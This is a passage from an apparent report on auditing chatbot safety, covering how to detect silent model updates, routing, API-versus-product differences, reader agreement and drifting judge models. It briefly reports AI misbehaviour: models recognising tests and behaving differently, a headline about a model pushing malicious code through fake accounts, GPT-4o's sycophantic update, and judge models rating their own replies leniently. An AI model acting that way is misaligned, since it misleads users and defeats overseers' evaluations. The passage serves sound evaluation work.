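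Models may recognise a staged conversation as a test and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this explains why newer models did better. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no chatbot that recognised their audit, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

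## Which system was tested, and how can an auditor tell that it changed?

A comparison between two personas or two wordings is fair only if the chatbot stays the same while the auditor tests them. She usually has to take this on trust, because a company can replace the model, edit the system prompt or send requests to different servers without changing the name on the screen. A change made without telling users is called a silent update.

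### The same questions for 30 days

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) caught several such changes by asking five chatbot configurations the same questions from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. In one prompt, Vasilyev asked the chatbot to score the long-term effect of each of 40 presidential actions, such as the Affordable Care Act, from −5 to +5. In another, he asked it to score 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. With each score, the chatbot had to give its confidence from 1 to 5 and a comment of up to 100 characters.

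Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces and opened a new temporary chat for every run. Vasilyev ran each prompt twice a day, the second time immediately after the first, for a total of 600 runs and 16,500 scored items. The questions were not about safety, but a safety auditor could use the same design.

The daily pairs let an auditor distinguish drift from chance variation. Two answers given minutes apart almost certainly come from the same system, so their differences show how much answers vary by chance. Differences between answers from different days also reflect anything that changed in between. If answers 25 days apart differ no more than answers from the same day, there is no sign of drift.

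On the scale for presidential actions, same-day answers differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because the order of the items changed rather than because the systems drifted overnight. Vasilyev shuffled the items every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs, so only the same-day pairs had identical prompts. An auditor can avoid confusing the effect of item order with drift by keeping one order throughout, or by using two different orders every day.

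After that first step, the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, except for Mistral. For Gemini and Claude, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot.

### Three changes

Those averages conceal three episodes in which the service itself seems to have changed.

Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16 percent longer, at 82.5 characters instead of 71.0. It rated the reforms as less effective and less disputed among experts, and it gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often. The January answer and the usual comment length returned for one day, 22 September. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic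 probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

Mistral's change was larger. On 27 September, the incognito mode in Vasilyev's account became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Comments on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, and comments on reforms from 23 to 87. Confidence fell by about one point, and the scores for presidential actions moved closer to zero. Mistral had announced a new interface in its release notes, so the change was partly disclosed, but it doesn't document which model runs behind the interface.

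On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Opus 5 gave unusually neutral answers at both effort settings, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. The share of zero scores, normally between 0.2 and 2.5 percent, rose to 8 percent at one setting and 14 percent at the other. Words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared in about twice as many comments as usual, and confidence fell by about half a point. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed.

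An auditor who tested Opus only that week would have described a more hesitant chatbot than the one people used for the rest of the month. Vasilyev's data can't show whether replies about self-harm or drugs also changed, or how many other users had the same experience.

### How the permutation test works

A chatbot's replies vary from day to day by chance, so Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether the differences were too large to be due to chance. Suppose an auditor measures the average reply length on four days before a suspected update and four days after it, and every later day has longer replies than every earlier one. If nothing had changed, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and every way of splitting the eight days into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of the 70 possible splits put the four days with the longest replies in the same group,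 either all after the update or all before it, so the p-value is 2 in 70, or 2.9 percent.

With three days on each side, there are only 20 ways to split the six days, so the p-value can't fall below 10 percent however large the change. An auditor who wants to meet the usual 5 percent threshold this way needs at least four days on each side.

For Sonnet, Vasilyev left out a day on which the model gave both dates, then went through all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Fewer than one in 10,000 produced a difference in comment length as large as the real one. Mistral had too many possible splits to check them all, so Vasilyev sampled a million at random.

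The auditor has to choose the split without looking at the results she is testing. The reported cutoff date determined Sonnet's split, but Vasilyev picked out Opus's five days for their unusual scores, so comparing them with the other days would almost guarantee a small p-value. Vasilyev therefore compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with the 21 days from the release onward. This put four ordinary days into the first group, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed at the 5 percent level.

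The test also treats days as interchangeable. If a chatbot's behaviour tends to carry over from one day to the next, similar days will cluster more often than the test allows for, so the p-values will be too small. For Sonnet, the one-day return to normal is reassuring because the cutoff date and the comments changed back together.

### Why asking the chatbot is weak evidence

An auditor can't rely on a chatbot to identify its own version, because the model can't inspect its own files. Its answer comes from its training or its system prompt, and either can be out of date.

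In Vasilyev's study, asking each model for its cutoff date revealed the change in Sonnet but not the one in Opus, which answered "end of May 2026" every day, including the five unusual days. Sonnet also gave two different dates on a single day. A new answer is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the system may have changed even if the answer hasn't.

### Earlier and longer records

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

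The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all the numbers in the test were prime. Whatever the number, the March version nearly always answered that it was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but it hadn't lost the ability to tell primes from other numbers, because neither version had that ability. The two versions also had different dates in their names, so the study didn't test whether one named version stays the same, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

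If a chatbot starts refusing a dangerous question about medicine, it may have become better at recognising danger, or it may now refuse anything that mentions medicine. A safety auditor can tell these apart only if she also sends harmless questions that resemble the dangerous one.

Vasilyev summarises two longer studies, both on politics. Cen and colleagues (2025) put questions to twelve models nearly every day during the 2024 US election season. The answers sometimes drifted slowly and sometimes changed abruptly. Some abrupt changes coincided with known updates, but others had no known cause. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) sent weekly queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for 36 weeks. The answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new model came out, and became more hedged over time.

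Weekly queries are enough to show a trend over 36 weeks, but they would have missed most of what happened to Sonnet in September 2026. Only one query would have fallen in the week it happened, and nobody could have told from that query whether the system had changed or just produced an unusual answer.

### Changes that companies have described

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested GPT-4o on Wednesday, Saturday and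 Monday morning would have tested three different systems under the same name.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who had talked with the model thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company released it anyway.

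Some changes to a chatbot are accidental. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, lists a bug that made some of Claude Sonnet 4's replies worse from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and another that affected Sonnet 4 and two other models from 26 August to 5 September. Both bugs affected the API as well as the chat product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the three bugs looked like normal variation at first. At the peak, 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

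One of the faults sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long texts. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that this routing was "sticky", so a session that had gone to the wrong server kept going there. If a fault affects 16 percent of conversations, an auditor who holds 20 separate conversations has a 97 percent chance of encountering it at least once. In a case audit of a single two-hour conversation, she has only a 16 percent chance, but if she does encounter the fault, it could affect every reply she reads.

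The faults also show the limits of an assurance that Anthropic's Jason Clinton had given a year earlier. Clinton responded to complaints about Claude 3 by explaining that every server loads the same file and that "the model file never changes" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A routing error can change what users receive even when the file stays the same.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code changed while the API did not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes:

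- From 4 March to 7 April, the model reasoned less by default, because the company had lowered the effort setting to make replies faster.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, and the quality of the code suffered.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed inconsistent, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The second change would be especially confusing in an audit, because two auditors could send identical messages and get different results if one of them took a long break during the conversation.

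### Reference sets

An auditor can watch for changes by regularly sending a small, fixed set of prompts, called a reference set, through an ordinary chat window. She might send each of 20 prompts twice a day, always in a fresh chat, from several days before the audit until several days after it. If the replies change partway through, she can analyse the periods before and after the change separately, as Vasilyev recommends for Mistral.

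The prompts should include some that the chatbot usually refuses, some that it usually answers, and some on which it varies. A prompt that the chatbot always refuses will reveal only a large change. The auditor can also track easily counted features, such as reply length or the number of hedging words, which can reveal a change that verdicts miss. For example, when Sonnet's comments became longer, the size of its scores for presidential actions hardly changed.

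A reference set detects changes only in what it covers. A set about drugs and dieting could have missed the change that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Checking more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 12 independent measures at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

Cost can also end the monitoring early. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost five dollars a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues.

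### Statistical tests through an API

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole batches of replies without deciding whether any reply is good. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts on two dates. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token. She then calculates

$$M = \bar k_{11} + \bar k_{22} - 2\,\bar k_{12}$$

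where $\bar k_{11}$ is the average number of matches between two replies from the first date, $\bar k_{22}$ is the average for the second date, and $\bar k_{12}$ is the average between a reply from one date and a reply from the other. If the system hasn't changed, all three averages should be about equal and $M$ should be close to zero. If replies from the same date match at 12 positions on average but replies from different dates match at only 9, $M$ is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. A permutation test then shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

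With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked, but it was much less effective when the only difference was a slightly less precise number format. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the models on 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had published. Those services may have changed since, but the result shows that a service can offer a model under its public name while running something different from the published files.

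Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead use token probabilities, which contain much more information than the words themselves. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests because of rounding, but their averages should stay the same until something in the system changes. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

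They followed 189 API services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which has been confirmed. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes, which is some evidence that an auditor can rely on its snapshots. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Anthropic's API didn't return them to Berry either, so this method could not have caught the faults of August 2025.

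The newer method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. With two candidate tokens, the chance of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between their scores and $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a tie gives each token a 50 percent chance. If an update shifts the difference from 0 to 0.02, the first token's chance jumps to 88 percent. At a temperature of 1, the same shift moves it only from 50 to 50.5 percent. And if the difference was already 1, the first token appears practically every time, before and after the update.

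To find such prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. On most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor later repeats these prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

If the model's files are public, she can also compare the API with a copy on her own computer. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test. For each prompt, she draws one reply from the API and typically 100 from her copy, then checks whether the API's reply looks ordinary among the copy's replies.

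| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | An account and regular runs, before and after the audit | Changes on topics outside the set, and small changes on any topic |
| Test on batches of replies | About 250 replies from each date, with the same settings | Very slight changes, and whether a change affects safety |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | Changes that don't affect the first token, and changes in the product alone |
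| Near-tied prompts | An API that allows a temperature near zero | Changes that leave the ties intact, and changes in the product alone |

The last two methods can be too sensitive for a safety audit. Token probabilities can reveal a single step of additional training, and one of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the software displayed tokens. A change flagged by either method is a reason to rerun the audit's own prompts, since only those results can show whether the chatbot has become more or less safe.

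### Routing, gradual rollouts and accounts

A product may also run several systems at once. In *The invisible orchestrator*, Sampaio (2025) describes how ChatGPT, starting with GPT-5, chooses a smaller or larger model for each request and decides whether to search the internet. The user doesn't see these decisions. Sampaio, a political scientist, argues that replication has gone from difficult in practice to "impossible in principle".

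That is true of an exact repetition, but an auditor can still measure how often the product as a whole fails. Suppose 80 percent of requests go to a model that fails 2 percent of the time and 20 percent go to one that fails 30 percent of the time, so the product fails 7.6 percent of the time. If the company starts splitting requests equally between them, the rate rises to 16 percent, although neither model has changed. A later auditor who gets 16 percent hasn't refuted the first figure, which was right for the old split.

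Sampaio recommends checking important findings on stable, open models. This is sensible for a researcher who uses a chatbot to analyse interviews, but it is little help to a safety auditor, whose finding is about one company's product and can't be confirmed on another model.

Routing can depend on what the user writes. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a safety measure that sends some conversations to models the company considers safer. A persona who openly describes distress might therefore reach a different model from one who only hints at it, and a comparison between the two would measure the router as well as the models.

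Gradual rollouts can also give users different systems at the same time. Mistral began moving accounts to its new interface on 14 September 2026, but Vasilyev's account didn't switch until the 27th. For almost two weeks, two auditors could have tested "Mistral" on the same day and reached opposite conclusions about how confident its answers were. An auditor can check for a gradual rollout by sending the reference set from two or more accounts at once. If the answers change on every account on the same day, the company has probably updated the whole service. If they change on only one, the cause may be a rollout, an A/B test or something specific to that account.

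Age and history are the account settings most likely to matter for safety. In notes on an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes extra restrictions on sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. That wording suggests that the restrictions depend on an estimate of the user's age as well as the birth date in the account. If the estimate draws on how the user writes, an auditor who poses as a 13-year-old but writes like an adult could miss protections that a real 13-year-old would get. OpenAI also found in 2025 that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A new test account has no memories, so the chatbot may behave better with it than with an account that a lonely teenager has used every night for a year.

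### "That was the API"

Companies can answer an audit by arguing that it tested the wrong system. After auditing GPT-4o, CCDH compared it with GPT-5. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of 120 responses and GPT-4o in 52. OpenAI replied that the study had tested the API, which has fewer safeguards than the chatbot, and that it didn't reflect improvements made in early October 2025. These included an updated model, routing to safer models and parental controls.

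OpenAI's reply, as Futurism reports it, didn't mention that the difference between the two rates is within the margin of error. The rates differ by 9 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points even if all the responses were independent. CCDH's figures are better evidence that both models often gave harmful answers than that GPT-5 was worse.

OpenAI's own measurements give some support to its point about the date. OpenAI scored the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 on test prompts that don't represent average traffic. The score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, where higher is better, and the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. However, the score for replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves rose only from 0.874 to 0.933. An August audit of emotional dependence would therefore have been badly out of date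 by October, while one of self-harm might still have been fairly accurate. The August scores also suggest that a critic who found problems in GPT-5's replies about mental health at the time would have been right.

An API test also omits a lot. Besides the system prompt, filters and memory, Torney's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* lists procedures for users in crisis, age checks and parental controls. Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, warns that an evaluation without these can score a version of the product that no teenager has ever used.

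But these extra layers don't always make the product safer. In CCDH's first audit, ChatGPT itself gave harmful replies to more of the prompts than the API did, although the researchers were also more persistent in the chat window. The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 appeared only in products built around the model, so API tests would have missed them. A company's safeguards are a reason the result might differ, but someone still has to test whether it does.

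Common Sense Media responds to the objection by testing the product itself by hand, using accounts set to a specific age. Torney acknowledges that an adult with a test account still isn't a teenager. This testing can also take weeks, so the product may have changed by the time the assessment is published. That leaves the audit open to OpenAI's other objection, that the results are out of date.

Auditors who need the API for many runs can also send a sample of the same prompts through the product on the same day. Suppose an auditor sends 60 prompts once each way and the verdicts differ on eight of them. If the product gave the safer reply all eight times, chance is unlikely to explain it, because eight coin tosses all land the same way less than 1 percent of the time. She should then describe her API results as an overestimate of the product's failures. If the eight split evenly, the objection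 is much weaker for those prompts, though a sample of this size could still miss a small difference.

The company could make the same comparison much more easily. It has records of which model handled each request, and it can run the auditor's prompts through its own product thousands of times with a teenager's account settings.

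## Will two readers find the same thing in a transcript?

Even if the chatbot stays the same and the auditor saves every reply, someone still has to decide which replies were harmful. Two people can read the same reply carefully and disagree. Two judge models can also disagree, and a judge model can change between audits.

### From a reading to a finding

Readers work from a codebook, the written rules for sorting replies into categories, or codes. Good rules cover borderline cases. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies how chatbots respond when a user who has mentioned suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to seek other help. One of its codes marks replies in which the chatbot presents itself as the user's source of support. An offer to keep talking isn't enough for the code to apply, but a reply that does present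 the chatbot this way still gets the code if it adds that a person would be better. Without these instructions, readers would probably disagree about many replies.

Readers usually learn the codebook by coding a few replies together and discussing their differences. They then code the rest without seeing each other's codes or, if possible, the chatbot's name. Afterwards they compare codes and settle disagreements by discussion, or ask a third reader to decide. Coding separately shows how much the verdicts depend on the reader. A second reader who only checks the first one's codes, as in CCDH's audit, can catch slips but can't show whether the two would have reached the same verdicts separately.

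Coding also exposes gaps in the rules. Nepal and colleagues had a code for replies in which the chatbot explores what keeps the user from seeking help. Their human reader noticed that in some replies the chatbot guessed at an obstacle and addressed it without asking, for instance by mentioning that a service is free and confidential, so the team split the code in two. After a change like this, readers have to recheck the replies they already coded.

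Codes can describe the course of a conversation as well as single replies. To check the claim that Bing declared its love after Roose had repeatedly refused to let it leave a subject, two readers could separately mark each time the chatbot tried to do so and whether Roose let it.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies that two readers code the same way. It is misleading when most replies are safe, because two readers who rarely mark anything as harmful will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

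$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of replies on which the readers agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two readers code 100 replies:

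| | Reader B: harmful | Reader B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A: safe | 5 | 85 |

Suppose readers A and B label the same 100 replies and agree on 90, so their observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.90. Each marks 10 percent of the replies harmful and 90 percent safe, so the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If B had marked every reply safe without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 90 replies, but kappa would have been 0. If harm were common, and both readers called 45 replies harmful and 45 safe, with the same 10 disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

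Both readers in the example would report that 10 percent of the replies were harmful, but each considers half of the replies on the other's list safe. A rate can therefore look reproducible even when readers disagree about which replies are harmful. An auditor who wants to publish one transcript to support an existence claim should choose it from the five that both readers marked.

Kappa is also imprecise with so few harmful replies. In the example, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. The auditor can narrow the interval by giving both readers extra replies that are likely to be harmful. But the auditor can't then use the share of harmful replies in the sample to estimate how common harm is, and kappa describes agreement only on that mixture of replies.

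### A mistake or a second reading?

Many researchers treat disagreement as an error that clearer rules and more training should reduce. There is some evidence that this works. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used shared criteria to rate how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. But many of the 229 remaining disagreements were large. The most common kind (27.5 percent) was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

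Other researchers think that some disagreement is a finding in itself. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists, also using shared criteria, rated 360 replies about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The differences were systematic, and the researchers used interviews to trace them to different clinical philosophies, including how much risk each psychiatrist would tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. More training could have made the three agree only if some of them had given up their own view of good care.

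Three psychiatrists are too few to show how widespread such differences are, but an auditor can find out which kind of disagreement she has by giving her readers some of the same replies again a few weeks later. If a reader contradicts his own earlier codes, he was careless or the rule is vague. If both readers repeat their codes and still differ, they are probably applying different standards. Their reasons also help her tell a mistake ("I missed the second paragraph") from a clinical opinion ("a direct order would drive this user away").

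Separating description from judgement also helps. Nepal and colleagues recorded only what each reply contained. They didn't grade replies as right or wrong, because nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat a referral that the user has refused. Readers should be able to agree on whether a reply mentions a crisis line, even if they disagree about whether the chatbot should have repeated the referral.

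Some descriptions still require interpretation. The human reader and the judge model reached a kappa of just 0.28 on whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, so Nepal and colleagues left that code out of their analysis. They published the figure so others can see the gap, but the study has no result on a behaviour that could matter a great deal to an isolated user.

An auditor can instead publish, for every reply, each reader's original code with a one-sentence reason, the final code and any remaining dissent. Anyone who regards disagreement as error can then calculate kappa from the original codes, while the reasons show how each reader interpreted the reply. In the example above, she would report that 5 percent of replies were harmful according to both readers and 15 percent according to at least one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues,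 2026) similarly calls on developers of tools that detect abusive language to document systematic disagreement between groups of annotators instead of averaging it away.

### Judge models

People can't read everything in a large audit. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues held 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, producing 41,450 replies. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused each referral up to ten times, then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

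Two judge models classified the replies. During each conversation, Mistral Small checked whether the latest reply still contained a referral, which determined whether the script sent another refusal. Later, xAI's Grok 4.3 coded all the replies using the codebook. The two models' labels for referrals matched in 98.6 percent of replies.

That figure hides disagreement about the replies that matter most, those that ended a series of refusals because Mistral Small found no referral. Grok found a referral in 209 of the 1,831 readable ones, or 11 percent. Recoding can't show how these conversations would have continued, because the script had already moved on. Nepal and colleagues credited each with one more refusal, which raised no chatbot's average by more than 0.21. The true effect could be larger, since a chatbot that was still recommending help might have kept doing so through several more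 refusals, but it could hardly explain a range from 0 to almost 10.

To test Grok's codes, one member of the team coded 100 replies without seeing them. Grok also coded 5,200 replies three times, at a temperature of 0.3 so that its answers could vary:

| What the reply did | Agreement with human reader | Kappa | Same code all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about barriers to seeking help | 99% | 0.88 | 99.3% |
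| Urged outside help | 95% | 0.87 | 97.7% |
| Contained a referral | 94% | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| Advised putting dangerous items out of reach | 94% | 0.88 | 99.5% |
| Named a specific resource | 91% | 0.86 | 83.1% |
| Offered to continue the conversation | 91% | 0.81 | 95.1% |
| Gave a limitation as a reason for human help | 89% | 0.77 | 98.8% |
| Asked about safety | 88% | 0.75 | 95.5% |
| Acknowledged the chatbot's limitations | 85% | 0.77 | 85.5% |
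| Presented itself as the user's support | 84% | 0.68 | 89.3% |

A consistent judge isn't necessarily right. When coding whether replies gave limitations as a reason for human help, Grok almost always repeated its own answers, but the human reader disagreed with it on 11 percent of replies. The high kappa for barriers depends on very few cases. An agreement of 99 percent and a kappa of 0.88 imply that Grok and the human reader both found the behaviour in only four of the 100 replies and disagreed on one other. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to 0.79. Only one person coded the sample, so how well two people would have agreed is unknown.

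Three other models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7, recoded 200 of the replies. On most codes, they ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as Grok 4.3. The clearest exception, and the code with the weakest agreement, was whether the chatbot presented itself as the user's support. Grok 4.3 found this in 35 percent of replies, Grok 4.7 in 28, Gemini in 23 and Claude in 14.5. Claude returned unreadable output for 69 replies and Gemini for 36, so their percentages cover fewer replies, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the study relies on this code for one of its more striking results, that chatbots which stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support.

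Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict does little to fix such problems. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated votes by the same judge shared most of their errors, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the design-effect formula, five votes from a Qwen3 judge give little more information than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax judge give about as much as 1.3.

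How closely a judge can match one person also depends on how closely people match each other. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the 27 doctors also rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were. Two doctors' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, and a doctor's and the judge's correlated at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician. But an individual doctor's rating is noisy. If the doctors' errors are independent, a judge that perfectly captured their shared view would correlate with one doctor at $\sqrt{0.41}$, or 0.64. The judge therefore captured much of what the doctors had in common, but not all of it.

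### Does a judge favour its own model?

Nepal and colleagues used the 117 replies that all four judges had coded to check whether judges favoured their own company's chatbots. A judge that did so should disagree with the other judges more often on those chatbots' replies. Claude matched the others' consensus 98.5 percent of the time on Anthropic's replies and 98.9 percent on the rest. For Gemini, the figures were 96.0 percent on Google's replies and 97.9 percent on the rest. These differences are small, but the check combined all the codes, so it could have missed favouritism on one of them. It also couldn't cover Grok 4.3, the judge that produced the results, because the sample contained no replies from the xAI chatbot in the full study.

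Weilnhammer and colleagues found a clearer effect when judges scored their own exact model. Four of the chatbots in their audit also judged their own and one another's conversations. Each scored its own conversations as less concerning than the other three did, by an average of 0.9 points on the study's 10-point scale. The researchers found no general effect when judges scored other models from the same company.

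This could happen without a model recognising its own writing. If training has favoured a certain kind of reassurance, the model will tend both to write such replies and to rate them highly. Whatever the cause, 0.9 points is enough to change which of two similar chatbots ranks higher.

Weilnhammer and colleagues write that no chatbot scored its own replies in their main results. This is true of the scores for whole conversations, which came from Claude Opus 4.5, a model they weren't testing. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots under test, scored the individual turns. It is safest to use a judge that isn't being tested and to have a second judge from another company score the same replies.

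### When the judge changes

A judge is a system that its provider can update. Perspective API, a free Google service, has scored text for toxicity since 2017. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) used it in February 2023 to rescore a well-known collection of about 100,000 prompts that had scores from 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. The paper also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The benchmark had been running for only about six months, but one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, where a lower rank means more toxic output.

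They advised using one version of the service to rescore all the text in a comparison. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so this will soon be impossible. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed point of comparison, but no one will be able to score new text in the same way.

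Language models used as judges have the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026), Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions of several models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The newer Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could make its scores match the older version's.

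The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so an auditor who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the scores, and the problem did not occur when the same model scored computer code. Safety audits of chatbot replies could give different results, but the contrast between proposals and code suggests that an auditor has to test a new judge on the kind of text she wants it to score.

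Newer judges aren't reliably better, either. Yang and colleagues found no dependable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next on four sets of judgements.

### Recoding old transcripts

An auditor who has kept the raw transcripts can tell a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot. Suppose a judge marks 12 percent of replies harmful in March, and its replacement marks 20 percent of September's replies harmful. The auditor can run the replacement on a sample of the March replies. If it marks 19 percent of them harmful, nearly all the increase comes from the change of judge. If it marks 12 percent, the chatbot's replies have probably become worse.

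This comparison can't show which judge is right, since the new one may be catching harm that the old one missed. To find out, she needs replies that people have already coded. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, extends this idea by having the current judge continuously rescore a fixed set of human-labeled texts. Changes in the product can't affect these texts, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. In tests with a real change from one Gemini model to another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. Li also warns against running an ordinary significance test after every new score, because this raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed.

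Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 test scores before a new judge replaces the old one. If the new judge gives most texts the same score, it shouldn't be used. If it ranks the texts differently from the old judge, the old material needs rescoring. If the ranking is the same but all the scores are higher or lower, a correction may be enough. In a safety audit, the test set should contain plenty of harmful replies, because otherwise even a good judge will give nearly every reply the same verdict.

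Human codes can also correct the judge's count. Suppose a judge flags 65 of 1,000 replies, and readers confirm that 16 of these are harmful. They then read 200 of the 935 replies it didn't flag and find one more harmful reply, which suggests about five among all 935. The best estimate of the harmful share is therefore about 2 percent, rather than the judge's 6.5 percent. This estimate is uncertain because the sample of 200 contained only one harmful reply. By the Wilson interval, the true share could be from about 1.7 to 4.2 percent.

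Hartmann and colleagues recommend judges with downloadable files and clear version numbers. A company can't change or withdraw such a judge once the auditor has a copy. Her human readers may still become stricter or more lenient over the years. To measure this, she can mix some old replies in with the new ones and have the readers code them again without seeing the earlier codes.

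## What can case audits learn from machine-learning benchmarks, and where do benchmarks fail too?

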